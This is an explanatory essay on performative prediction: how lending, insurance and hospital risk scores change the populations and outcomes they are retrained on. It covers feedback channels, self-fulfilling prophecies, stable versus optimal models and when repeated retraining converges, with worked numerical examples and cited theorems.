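# Risk-scoring models that change the populations they score

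## How a risk score changes the data it will learn from

A risk score is a number that a statistical model assigns to a person, place or property to estimate the chance or cost of a bad outcome. Lenders score applicants for the chance of default, insurers score drivers and houses for expected claims, hospitals score patients for the chance of returning soon after discharge, and police forces score neighbourhoods for crime. Institutions use these scores to set prices, refuse loans, and send nurses or patrol cars. These actions affect the people and places scored, and institutions then use records of what happened to train the next version of the model.

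Machine-learning researchers call prediction performative when using a model changes the data it is meant to predict. The term and its mathematical theory come from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021). Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source that the model does not affect, and the theory drops that assumption. An economist raised this problem in business forecasting as early as 1928, and a sociologist gave one form of it a lasting name in 1948.

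### One lender, one year of loans

Suppose a lender uses a model to price one-year personal loans. Each application supplies the model's inputs, called features: income, existing debt, missed payments, and the number of open credit lines. A year later, the lender records an outcome, 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. Fitting the model means choosing θ so that the scores for past borrowers are as close as possible to their recorded outcomes.

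Closeness is usually measured with a loss, a penalty for each miss. Squared loss is a common choice. If a borrower with a score of 0.10 defaults, the penalty is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81, and if the borrower repays, it is 0.10² = 0.01. In a group where one borrower in ten defaults, giving everybody a score of 0.10 produces an average penalty of 0.09, while giving everybody 0.20 produces 0.10. No other single score has a lower average penalty for that group than 0.10, so fitting by squared loss pulls scores towards the default rates in the records.

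A model is calibrated if, among the people who receive a given score, the share who default equals the score. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats this as the basic condition for a valid probability forecast. The condition is weak, because a model that gives every applicant the average default rate meets it without distinguishing between applicants.

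The lender charges 12% interest to applicants who score near 0.10, charges less below that and more above it, and refuses anyone over 0.25. Every January it retrains the model on data gathered while the previous version was in use. Those data cover particular people paying particular interest rates, and the old model helped determine both. So the new model can be perfectly calibrated to the loans in the data and still be wrong about the loans it is about to price. Perdomo and colleagues instead call for calibration against the outcomes that follow from acting on the prediction.

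A chance rise or fall in one year's defaults shifts the model, which then changes the next year's data. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that confidence intervals for the model that retraining is moving toward can miss it much more often than their stated error rate if they allow only for the current round's sampling noise.

### Four channels

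The lender's decisions can reach next year's file by four routes, and it matters a good deal which one is at work.

The outcome effect is a change in a person's outcome caused by the decision the score led to. On a loan of £10,000, raising the interest rate from 12% to 18% adds £600 to what the borrower owes at the end of the year, and some borrowers who could have repaid the smaller sum will be unable to repay the larger one. Their features stay the same, but the outcome given those features changes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, suggest that a lender could deal with this by predicting default separately for each interest rate. That seems right, but it requires records of similar people who paid different rates. If the score alone sets the rate, applicants with identical files always pay the same rate, so there is nothing to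 compare. The outcome effect is a common textbook example, but it had drawn little study in at least one field. When Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sorted 24 papers on algorithmic fairness in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, they listed only one under this heading.

A strategic response is a change people make to their recorded features to get a better score. Suppose past borrowers with many open credit lines defaulted more often, so the model penalises open lines. Applicants find this out and close two unused cards the week before they apply. Their recorded features change, but their income, habits and chance of repaying stay the same. In an example from Pagan and colleagues, applicants instead open credit lines to improve their scores. Whether applicants open or close lines depends on what the formula rewards.

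When applicants respond to a risk score, they can change both the mix of features in the data and the relation between those features and default. If risky people acquire safe-looking files and remain risky, the default rate among safe-looking files must rise. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) therefore lets both the features and their relation to default depend on the model when applicants manipulate their files. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) notes that writers on strategic response usually place the effect in the features. The old relation between features and default can survive when applicants really improve. An applicant who pays off a debt because the score rewards it, for example, may become a safer borrower as well as a safer-looking one. Pagan and colleagues put improvement and gaming in separate classes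 for this reason, though they acknowledge that published models often blur the two.

A risk score can change the data it will learn from by leading people to game it. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) reports a test that used a public credit data set and simulated applicants who alter their features. The test checked how often prediction intervals contained the true value, when they were built to do so 90% of the time. As manipulation grew, intervals tuned on the original data did so much less than 90% of the time. Retraining the model and then tuning on fresh data did much better, but the intervals were wider. Because the manipulation was simulated, the test doesn't measure how much real applicants game their scores.

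Features can also change without anyone trying to game the score. A borrower who repays gets a better credit record and one who defaults gets a worse one, so this year's lending decision affects the data in next year's application. This may be the larger effect for a lender with repeat customers.

Entry and exit occur when people join or leave the scored population because of the price or treatment their score brings. At 18% interest, someone with a secure job and a second offer goes elsewhere, while someone with no other offer signs. This changes the population even if no individual's features or outcome change. If the people who leave differ from those who stay in recorded features, the mix of features shifts. If they differ in ways the file doesn't record, such as having savings at another bank or a parent who would help out, the default rate rises at every value of the features, just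 as it would if the interest had pushed people into default. In an example from Pagan and colleagues, speech-recognition products work less well for non-native speakers. Some of them stop using the products, and the developers then collect training data from native speakers only.

The last channel is selective observation, where outcomes are recorded only, or mostly, for the cases the score selected. The lender has applications from the people it refused but no repayment records for them. Refusal may well change those people's lives, but selective observation changes the data even if the population stays the same.

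Valdrighi and colleagues construct an extreme case in which one round of retraining can move a model as far from the right answer as its parameter's range allows, even though the model does not change the applicants themselves. Nine in ten applicants belong to one type and one in ten to another, and all of them would repay. The model has a single parameter, which runs from 0 to some ceiling. Raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for the rare type and lowers it for the common type by the same amount. On complete records, the best available setting is 0, which treats the types alike. But at any setting above 0, the lender refuses the common type and sees only the rare type repaying, so the ceiling fits its records best. The example is contrived, because with only one parameter, any change to the prediction for one type also changes the prediction for the other. A more flexible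 model would avoid this problem but would still have no evidence about nine tenths of its applicants.

Selective observation is easy to confuse with exit, because the lender sees no outcome whether it refuses an applicant or the applicant declines the loan. The lender decides using the features in the file, so among the applicants it accepts, the default rate for a given set of features is unbiased. The danger is in applying the model to kinds of files the lender never accepted. An applicant who declines decides partly on private knowledge, so exit biases the default rate even for kinds of files the lender sees often.

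The mathematical theory represents most of this with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data produced when the model with parameters θ is in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that the map assumes no particular mechanism. This generality helps in proving theorems but is less useful to a lender deciding how to respond to a bad year. Selective observation does not fit the standard map, which assumes that every outcome is observed, so Valdrighi and colleagues had to add a separate step to represent it.

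### Change that would have come anyway

Default rates also change for reasons unconnected with the lender, such as a factory closing or a jump in fuel prices. Fybish and Susnjak call such shifts exogenous and shifts that come from using the model endogenous. They also separate covariate shift, in which only the mix of features changes, from concept shift, in which the relation between features and outcomes changes. Either kind of shift can be exogenous or endogenous. A triage tool that alters which patients come to a hospital causes a covariate shift, and so does an ageing population, but only the first shift is endogenous. The pattern in the data therefore does not show whether the model caused a change.

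A model caused a change in the data if the change would not have happened had the lender kept using last year's model, or no model. In the basic theory, the distribution map depends only on the model, so deploying the same model in two different years must yield the same data, and any difference between the years is drift from outside. This inference is less reliable for real lenders because applicants take time to learn what a score rewards, so an unchanged model can produce a response in its second year that it did not produce in its first. Later versions of the theory allow for this by letting the data depend on the population's earlier state as well as the current model.

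Outside drift and feedback also compound. Suppose a recession adds two percentage points to the default rate. The retrained model then gives higher scores, so the lender charges more interest, which causes some defaults the following year that would not have happened without the model.

### A default rate that rises after a price rise

The channels are hard to tell apart in the following case. Last year the lender made 1,000 loans to applicants who scored near 0.10, and 100 of those borrowers defaulted. In January it raises the interest rate in this band from 12% to 18%, and raises rates in worse bands by more. A year later the default rate in the band is 14%.

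The outcome effect alone could explain this. In that case, the same sort of people took out 1,000 loans, and the extra interest caused 40 more of them to default.

The default rate could also rise because safer borrowers leave. Perhaps the band always held 500 people with a true default risk of 4% and 500 with a risk of 16%, whose files looked the same. Together they would produce 20 plus 80 defaults, or 10% overall. If 400 of the safer borrowers go elsewhere at the new interest rate, the remaining 600 would produce 4 plus 80 defaults, or 14%, even though the higher interest has not reduced anyone's chance of repaying.

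Borrowers may also respond strategically. Suppose the worse bands become so expensive that 500 people with a true risk of 22% close some credit lines to move into this band. The original 1,000 borrowers still default at 10%, which makes 100 defaults, and the newcomers add 110. The band's default rate is again 14% (210 in 1,500).

In all three stories, retraining raises the estimate for files of this kind from 0.10 to 0.14, and the new estimate matches the records. But each story calls for a different remedy. If the interest caused the defaults, cutting it would prevent some of them. If the interest drove good customers away, cutting it would bring them back but prevent no defaults among those who stayed. If the problem is closed credit lines, the lender should give less weight to a feature that anyone can change quickly.

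If only one effect were operating, the lender could identify it from the number of loans, which would be 1,000, 600 or 1,500. In real bands the effects are mixed, and demand also changes with advertising and competitors' prices. If 400 borrowers left and 400 others arrived, the count would not change. Selective observation cannot be the full explanation if the lender accepted everyone in the band in both years, but a recession could be. An experiment that cut the interest rate for randomly chosen borrowers after they had signed would isolate the outcome effect, because by then nobody can turn down the loan or tidy up their credit file.

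*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) describes a test for beliefs in general that fits this case well. The test is whether the outcome would change if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. Here, the lender would give the same borrower a different score. The borrower's chance of default would change only in the first story.

### Predictions that fulfil or defeat themselves

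A prediction is self-fulfilling when acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating when acting on it makes the outcome less likely. A default prediction is self-fulfilling if it leads a lender to charge a high interest rate that brings on the default. Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example of each kind. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment because of a forecast that a patient will probably die, after which the patient dies. A forecast that a patient will probably be readmitted within weeks can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

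Institutions often want a risk score to be self-defeating, but this still complicates retraining. The hospital's records now include patients with high-risk features who were not readmitted. A model fitted to those records will give such patients lower scores, and if the hospital stops their follow-up care because of those scores, readmissions will rise again.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, thought such reactions made economic forecasting impossible. In a 1928 book described in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), he wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each endlessly trying to guess what the other will guess. Morgenstern thought this made forecasting social events different in kind from forecasting natural ones.

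In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) named the kind of prediction that causes itself to come true. In Merton's invented example, a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money from a solvent bank, and the withdrawals ruin it. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does not affect its orbit. Merton's main subject was race in America. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that Black workers were strikebreakers, and this exclusion left many of those workers with little other than strikebreaking to live on. As evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton observes that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had since admitted Black members. In a footnote, Merton sets aside the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that prevents itself from coming true.

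Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start, which fits the lender's case awkwardly. It is unclear whether 0.14 was false before the lender raised its interest rate, because a borrower's chance of default always depends on the rate. Biggs broadens the condition to include arbitrary beliefs, meaning that a different belief would have produced a different reality, and this version covers risk scores. Biggs also adds a requirement that Merton left implicit, that at least some of the people involved must mistake the order of causes. Merton called the result a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites events as proof of having been right from the start. A lender is in the same position if it checks its retrained model against its own loan book, finds an excellent match and looks no further.

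Grunberg and Modigliani replied to Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon did so the same year, writing about election polls. Grunberg and Modigliani separated public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them. If R(s) is the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the forecast s, a public forecast comes true when R(s) = s. In a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. The curve R runs from the left edge to the right edge, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. At least one forecast, called a fixed point, therefore comes true after publication.

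Suppose a group of borrowers would default at a rate of 8% if the lender gave them a score of zero, and each percentage point of score adds 0.2 of a point through the interest they pay. A score of 8% brings a default rate of 9.6%, so it is too low, while a score of 10% brings a rate of exactly 10%. The 0.2 is the feedback strength, b, which is the amount by which the average recorded outcome rises when the score in use rises by one unit. For a self-defeating score, b is negative. Suppose 30% of a group of patients would return to hospital without extra care, and the hospital scales its care so that each percentage point of score removes half a point of risk. A score of 30% then brings a return rate of 15%, while a score of 20% brings a rate of exactly 20%. The 20% score is calibrated, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the hospital dropped the extra care.

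The argument holds only if the response has no jumps, and institutions often act on thresholds. Suppose a hospital treats everyone who scores 20% or more, and treatment cuts the risk from 25% to 15%. Any forecast below 20% leads to an outcome of 25%, and any forecast of 20% or more leads to 15%, so no forecast is right. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related problem in a model of markets under uncertainty, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. A response curve can also touch the diagonal more than once, in which case more than one forecast can be right. For Merton's bank, either "it will fail" or "it will survive" would come true if depositors believed it.

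Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that, to find the fixed point, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole of R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and might never learn it. Perdomo's 2025 paper largely resolves this problem for forecasts that affect outcomes but not features. It shows that a forecaster who may randomise can efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on average, and within many subgroups at once, even when the response has jumps. In the threshold example, mixing forecasts just under and just over 20% in equal parts gives an average outcome of 20%. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass every test of this kind and still explain none of the variation in who has the bad outcome.

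Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that the economists of 1954 studied a single public forecast about a whole economy, whereas a lender's scoring model gives each person a separate score, can change people's features as well as their outcomes, and comes from a restricted family of formulas that may contain no perfect predictor. Because of that restriction, a model that stays the same when retrained on data it has influenced may not be the model with the smallest error.

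## A model that fits its own effects and a model that does best

A lender whose model changes its own data may want a model that retraining will not change, or the model that makes the smallest errors once it is in use. When the data come from a fixed source, the same model meets both goals. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the two goals can require different models when the model in use affects the data.

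### Two definitions

Both definitions use the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data produced when model θ is in use. The lender doesn't know the map and sees only samples from D(θ) for the models it has used.

Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of model θ on data gathered while model φ was in use. Here θ makes the predictions, while φ set the interest rates. The performative risk of a model is its average loss when it does both jobs:

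PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A stable model, θₛ, has the lowest loss of any model on the data that θₛ itself produces:

θₛ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ))

An optimal model, θₒ, has the lowest performative risk of any model:

θₒ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

The formula for the stable model evaluates every candidate θ on the same data, while the formula for the optimal model evaluates each candidate on the data it would produce if deployed.

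A lender can use its own records to check whether its model is stable. It refits the model to data gathered under the current version, and if no other version fits those data better, the current one is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces are never evidence against it. Checking whether a model is optimal is much harder because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, it means comparing all possible models, each on the data it would produce, and the lender has no data from models it has never used.

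### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A single feature X is either +1 or −1. The outcome is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX, the model predicts ½ + θX, and the loss is the squared error. In a lending version, X is +1 for applicants who missed a payment last year and −1 for everyone else, and an outcome of 1 is a default. Then μ measures how strongly payment history predicts default without any feedback, and ε is the feedback strength. Setting both to 0.2 makes the default rates far too high for a real loan book but keeps the arithmetic short.

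If the lender gave everyone a score of ½, 70% of the applicants with a missed payment would default, and 30% of the others would. Ordinary training on those data gives θ = 0.2, which predicts exactly these rates. But once the lender uses that model, applicants with a missed payment score 20 points above ½, which raises their default rate by a fifth of that, or 4 points, from the predicted 70% to 74%. Prediction and outcome match only when θ = μ + εθ, so the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, which correctly predicts a 75% default rate for applicants with a missed payment.

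To find the optimal model, the lender needs the average squared error at every θ, which is PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². With these numbers, that is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333.

| Model | θ | Prediction for X = +1 | Default rate for X = +1 | Loss from chance | Loss from miscalibration | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.194 |
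| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The figures for X = −1 are the mirror image, with the same losses. The loss from chance is p(1 − p), where p is the true default rate. It remains even when the prediction is exactly p, and it shrinks as p moves away from ½, because outcomes that nearly always go the same way are easy to predict. The loss from miscalibration is the square of the difference between the prediction and p.

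The optimal model predicts 0.833 where 0.767 occurs, and this miscalibration adds 0.0044 to its error. But the higher score also raises the default rate from 75% to 76.7%, which makes defaults more predictable and reduces its error by 0.0086. The optimal model has the lowest error because it causes extra defaults among people with a missed payment and prevents some among everyone else. "Stable" therefore means only that a model is self-consistent, and "optimal" means only that it has the least error, so neither word implies that the model is good for the people it scores.

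A lender that already uses the stable model would have trouble discovering that the optimal model does better. On the lender's existing loan book, the optimal model has an average loss of 0.1944, against 0.1875 for the stable one, so the lender would reject it in an ordinary comparison. Its advantage appears only after deployment, when the data change and its loss falls to 0.1833. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into learning, which is doing well on current data, and steering, which is moving the data to where errors are smaller. Relative to the stable model, the optimal model adds 0.0069 to the loss through learning and removes 0.0111 through steering. If the lender deployed it and then retrained as usual, the new fit would be θ = 0.267, most of the way back to the stable model.

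Chance alone can separate the stable model from the optimal one if the score affects how random the outcomes are. The gap doesn't require a formula too limited to fit the data. In the coin example, the stable model matches the default rate in both groups exactly. The gap also widens quickly as feedback increases. At ε = 0.29, the stable model is 0.28 and the optimal model is 0.48. The optimal model then predicts a 98% default rate for people with a missed payment, when 84% of them default.

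The choice of loss matters too. Squared error is one of many proper scoring rules, which give an honest probability the best expected score when the forecast can't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for a yes-or-no outcome and a known limit on the strength of feedback, some proper rule makes the best-scoring forecast as accurate as desired. With three possible outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee inaccuracy below a certain level. So a lender that forecasts only default or repayment could in principle choose a loss that nearly removes the overshoot, but a lender that also forecasts late payment has no such guarantee.

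### How far apart the two models can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within a fixed distance of every optimal one:

distance between θₒ and θₛ ≤ 2Lε/γ

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If the parameters of two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε. This difference is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points in one data set would have to move to turn it into the other. L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best fit. On fixed data, moving the parameters a distance d from the best fit adds at least (γ/2)d² to the average loss.

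To prove the bound, let d be the distance between the two models. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss exceeds the stable model's by at least (γ/2)d². On its own data, the optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data. So switching from the stable model's data to its own must lower the optimal model's loss by at least (γ/2)d². But the data move by at most εd, which can change the loss by at most Lεd. Hence (γ/2)d² ≤ Lεd, and dividing by d gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

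In the coin example, θ can't exceed ½ because predictions must remain probabilities. Changing one applicant from repaid to defaulted then changes the squared error by at most 1, so L = 1, while γ = 2 and ε = 0.2. The bound is 0.2 and the true distance is 0.083. The bound is loose but still useful, since it puts the optimal model between 0.05 and 0.45. However, a lender needs to know ε to use it, and can't learn from one model's data how the data would change under another model.

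The bound is too loose to be useful when 2Lε/γ is at least the distance from the stable model to the edge of the allowed range. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs such a case, in which the stable model is the worst one available. The data consist of one number, z, which always equals εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², where β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data move. Performative risk is then (γ/2 − εβ)θ², and the stable model is θ = 0. If ε is greater than γ/(2β), the coefficient of θ² is negative, so every other model has a lower risk than the stable one.

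With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.6 and θ between −1 and 1, the bound is 1.2. Every allowed model is within 1 of θ = 0, so the bound excludes none of them. Repeated retraining would still converge to θ = 0.

This example depends heavily on its unusual loss. Adding ½z² turns it into half the squared error, ½(z − θ)². On any fixed data set the added term is a constant, so both losses train the same model. Yet under the squared error, θ = 0 has no error and is the best model instead of the worst. The example proves that stable models are not guaranteed to perform well, but it doesn't show that stable risk scores are usually bad. It also shows that a term that doesn't affect ordinary training can reverse the ranking of models when the models change the data.

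Finding the optimal model takes more than retraining. If performative risk has a single valley, the lender can make small changes to the model, observe the results and keep going in the direction that lowers the risk. Miller and colleagues prove that it has this shape when ε is below γ/(2β) and data from a blend of two models is no harder to predict than a blend of the two models' data. They also propose estimating the distribution map first and then calculating the best model from the estimate. With either method, the lender has to test models on real applicants even though it expects to replace those models.

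### Low error is not welfare

An obvious objection is that prediction error is the wrong thing to minimise. A construction that Perdomo built for a different purpose illustrates this objection. Everyone gets the same score, and the default rate is one percentage point above the score when the score is ½ or less, and one point below it when the score is higher. Mixing scores just around ½ gives forecasts that match outcomes on average, but the performative risk is about 0.25, the highest possible. Scoring everyone 0 leads to a default rate of 1%, and scoring everyone 1 leads to a default rate of 99%. Both choices have a performative risk of 0.01, which is optimal, so a lender minimising performative risk has no reason to prefer a loan book in which nearly everyone repays to one in which nearly everyone defaults.

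The problem can also arise when a high score helps patients. If the sign of ε in the coin example is reversed, a high score brings a patient extra care and lowers the chance of returning to hospital. The stable model is then θ = 0.167, and 66.7% of high-risk patients return. The optimal model, θ = 0.143, gives those patients lower scores and therefore less care, and 67.1% of them return. Preventing readmissions brings the rate closer to ½ and makes outcomes harder to predict, so the model that minimises error prevents slightly fewer readmissions.

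*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) treats average accuracy as a social welfare function in which people benefit only from correct predictions about themselves. This is an odd assumption to make about borrowers, who generally want the loan whether or not the lender's prediction is correct.

The usual reply is that the theory doesn't require the loss to measure error. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, give the example of a loss equal to 1 − y, where y is 1 if a student graduates. This loss ignores the prediction and penalises failure to graduate, so the optimal model is the one that leads to the most graduations. The definitions of performative risk and of stable and optimal models still apply.

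The reply is correct, but it changes what the score is. Suppose that 80% of the lender's applicants have missed a payment, and that the loss is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. In the coin example with positive feedback, the average default rate is 0.62 + 0.12θ. It is lowest at θ = 0, where it is 62%, compared with 66% under the model with the least squared error. At θ = 0 everyone gets a score of ½, although 70% of one group and 30% of the other default. That score may be a good basis for setting interest rates, but it is useless as a forecast, and the lender still needs forecasts to decide how much money to hold against losses. Retraining doesn't help with such a loss either, because all models have the same average loss on any fixed data set, so every model is stable.

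Kim and Perdomo deal with this by separating the forecast from the decision. Their model estimates the chance of the outcome for each person under each possible decision, such as each interest rate, and the institution then picks the decision that best serves its objective. The same model can be used for many objectives, including conflicting ones. Their method needs training data in which the institution assigned decisions at random. It also assumes that decisions affect outcomes but not features, so it does not cover applicants who change their files in response to the model.

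Somebody must also decide what counts as welfare and how to record it. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* notes that if a system gives more weight to people who say they have more at stake, people have a reason to exaggerate. Recorded outcomes are also an incomplete guide to welfare. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that a default costs the lender money but also makes the borrower poorer, and that standard models usually leave out the borrower's loss. Counting defaults as harm would capture some of that loss but not what borrowers gain from credit, and a lender can always eliminate defaults by refusing everyone.

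## When repeated retraining settles and when it does not

A lender that retrains every January can reach a stable model without looking for one. In the coin example, where μ and ε are both 0.2, a lender that starts at θ = 0 moves to 0.2 at its first retraining, then to 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496. Each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to the stable model, 0.25. When feedback is stronger, the same routine can alternate between two models indefinitely or produce increasingly absurd scores.

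### The convergence theorem

Write G(θ) for the model that best fits the data D(θ). Retraining replaces θ with G(θ), so a model is stable when G(θ) = θ. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever model it starts from, if

ε < γ/β

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

As before, ε is the sensitivity and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards, which is the least its slope rises when the parameters move up by one unit. The proof uses this slope because it measures how strongly a data point pulls the parameters up or down. β is the most the slope can change when a data point or the parameters move by one unit. A loss is smooth if it has such a β, and strongly convex if γ is above zero. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a given pull moves its lowest point.

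The proof takes two models, θ and φ, a distance d apart, and bounds the distance between them after retraining. It is easiest to follow with a single parameter. G(φ) is the best fit to the data that φ produces, so the average loss on those data has zero slope at G(φ). The data that θ produces differ from these by at most εd, which can change the slope at G(φ) from zero to at most βεd. On θ's data, the slope is zero at G(θ) and grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from there. The distance between G(θ) and G(φ) is therefore at most βεd/γ. With several parameters, the slope becomes a gradient and the argument is essentially the same.

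If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together by at least a fixed proportion. This includes a model and its successor, so each change is smaller than the last by at least that proportion. The changes therefore add up to a finite distance, and the models converge to a stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to bring them closer together without changing either.

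For the squared error in the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The further ε is below 1, the faster retraining settles. If each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by 0.2, the lender can start 0.25 away and get within 0.001 in four rounds. If the factor is 0.99, it needs about 550 rounds, which is too slow to be useful at one retraining a year.

The theorem also assumes that the lender sees the whole distribution D(θ). Perdomo and colleagues prove a weaker result for a lender with a limited number of records. If ε is below γ/(2β) and the lender has enough records in each round, the models reach a small neighbourhood of the stable model and stay near it. With ten features and one outcome, halving the size of that neighbourhood multiplies the records needed in each round by 2¹¹, or about 2,000. The guarantee covers the worst case, and a real lender may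 need far fewer.

### What happens when a condition fails

Suppose a hospital gives all its patients the same score, and treats everybody if the score is ½ or more and nobody if it is lower. Every treated patient stays well and every untreated patient returns. If the hospital starts with a score of 0, everyone returns, so retraining gives a score of 1. Then everyone gets treatment and nobody returns, so retraining gives 0. The scores alternate between 1 and 0 forever, each with the maximum squared error of 1. This example, from Perdomo and colleagues, has no stable model. No finite ε describes it, because moving the score from just under ½ to ½ changes every outcome. The optimal score is ½, with a squared error of 0.25.

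Retraining can also fail to settle when the response is smooth but too strong. Let the outcome be 1 + εθ, where θ is the model's estimate, and let the loss be the squared error, so that each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. At ε = 1, the estimate rises by 1 every round and there is no stable model. At ε = 1.5, the stable model is θ = −2, but retraining moves the estimate away from it. An estimate that starts at 0 goes to 1, 2.5 and 4.75.

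Weak feedback alone does not guarantee convergence, because the conditions on the loss also matter. If the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is 0.01θ, retraining alternates between −1 and 1 and never reaches the stable model at 0. This loss is a straight line in θ, so the best fit is always at one end of the range, however small y is. Perdomo and colleagues obtain a similar cycle, between 2 and −5 at ε = 0.1, from a loss that is strongly convex but has a sharp kink. A lender would not choose either loss.

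### A simulated credit market

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on 18,357 records from a public credit data set, with 10 features per record. Defaults made up 45% of the records. Simulated applicants could manipulate three features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real-estate loans they held. Each applicant changed these to lower their predicted risk, subject to a penalty that rose with the square of the change. Their best response was to shift each of the three features by ε times the model's coefficient on it. Features were scaled to a standard deviation of one, so at ε = 0.01 applicants would shift a feature with a coefficient of 1 by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Manipulation never affected whether an applicant defaulted.

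The lender used logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, with a penalty on large coefficients that set γ at about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.027, and 0.01 was the only tested value in that range. Retraining converged within a few rounds at small values of ε and diverged at large ones.

Another method adjusts the model by one small step each round instead of refitting it completely. The theorem for this method has a stricter condition, which none of the tested values met, but the method also converged when ε was small. Meeting the theorems' conditions therefore guarantees convergence, but retraining can still converge when they are not met.

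The simulation shows how conservative the theorem is, but not whether real lenders' models settle. All the simulated applicants knew the model, responded immediately and made the best possible change, and the researchers chose ε themselves. The theorem is conservative partly because ε counts every shift in the data, including shifts that don't change the best-fitting model. For example, if a new price merely attracts more young applicants, and the model already predicts correctly at every age, retraining returns the same model however large the shift.

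### A fixed signal plus feedback

A more recent theorem ignores such harmless movements. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average outcome for people with features x is

s(x) + b × (the score in use for x)

Here s(x) is a signal that doesn't depend on the model, and b is the feedback strength. The institution retrains by minimising the squared error plus δ times the square of the score, where δ is a penalty that pulls scores towards zero. If people with features x have an average outcome of m, the best score for them is m/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore follows a simple rule:

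new score = (s + b × old score)/(1 + δ)

This rule leaves the score s/(1 + δ − b) unchanged, and each round multiplies the distance from that score by b/(1 + δ). Unless the institution starts there, retraining converges exactly when |b| < 1 + δ. Unlike ε < γ/β, this condition is both necessary and sufficient. A large enough penalty can therefore make retraining settle however strong the feedback is.

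The penalty makes the score settle below the average outcome, at that average divided by 1 + δ. Suppose a score predicts a customer's yearly insurance claims, s is £200 and b is 1.5, perhaps because higher prices drive away healthier customers. Without a penalty, scores that start at zero go to £200, £500, £950 and £1,625, and keep rising. With δ = 1 they settle at £400, but at that score the average claim is £800, so an insurer that charged the settled score would collect half of what it paid out.

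Hardt acknowledges that only the ranking survives, not the absolute numbers. If b is the same for everyone, people with a higher s still get a higher score. That may be enough for a video platform deciding what to show first, but lenders and insurers need the absolute numbers to set prices.

Hardt proposes converting the settled score into the one that would be stable without a penalty, s/(1 − b). This works well for strongly self-defeating scores. Suppose half of a group of patients would return to hospital without extra care, and each point of score removes 1.5 points of risk until no risk is left. Plain retraining alternates between 50% and 0. With δ = 1 it settles at 14.3%, which converts to 20%, and a score of 20% brings a return rate of 20%. For the insurer, however, the conversion gives −£400. When b is above 1 and s is positive, no positive score is both stable and accurate, so the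 conversion cannot recover a useful score.

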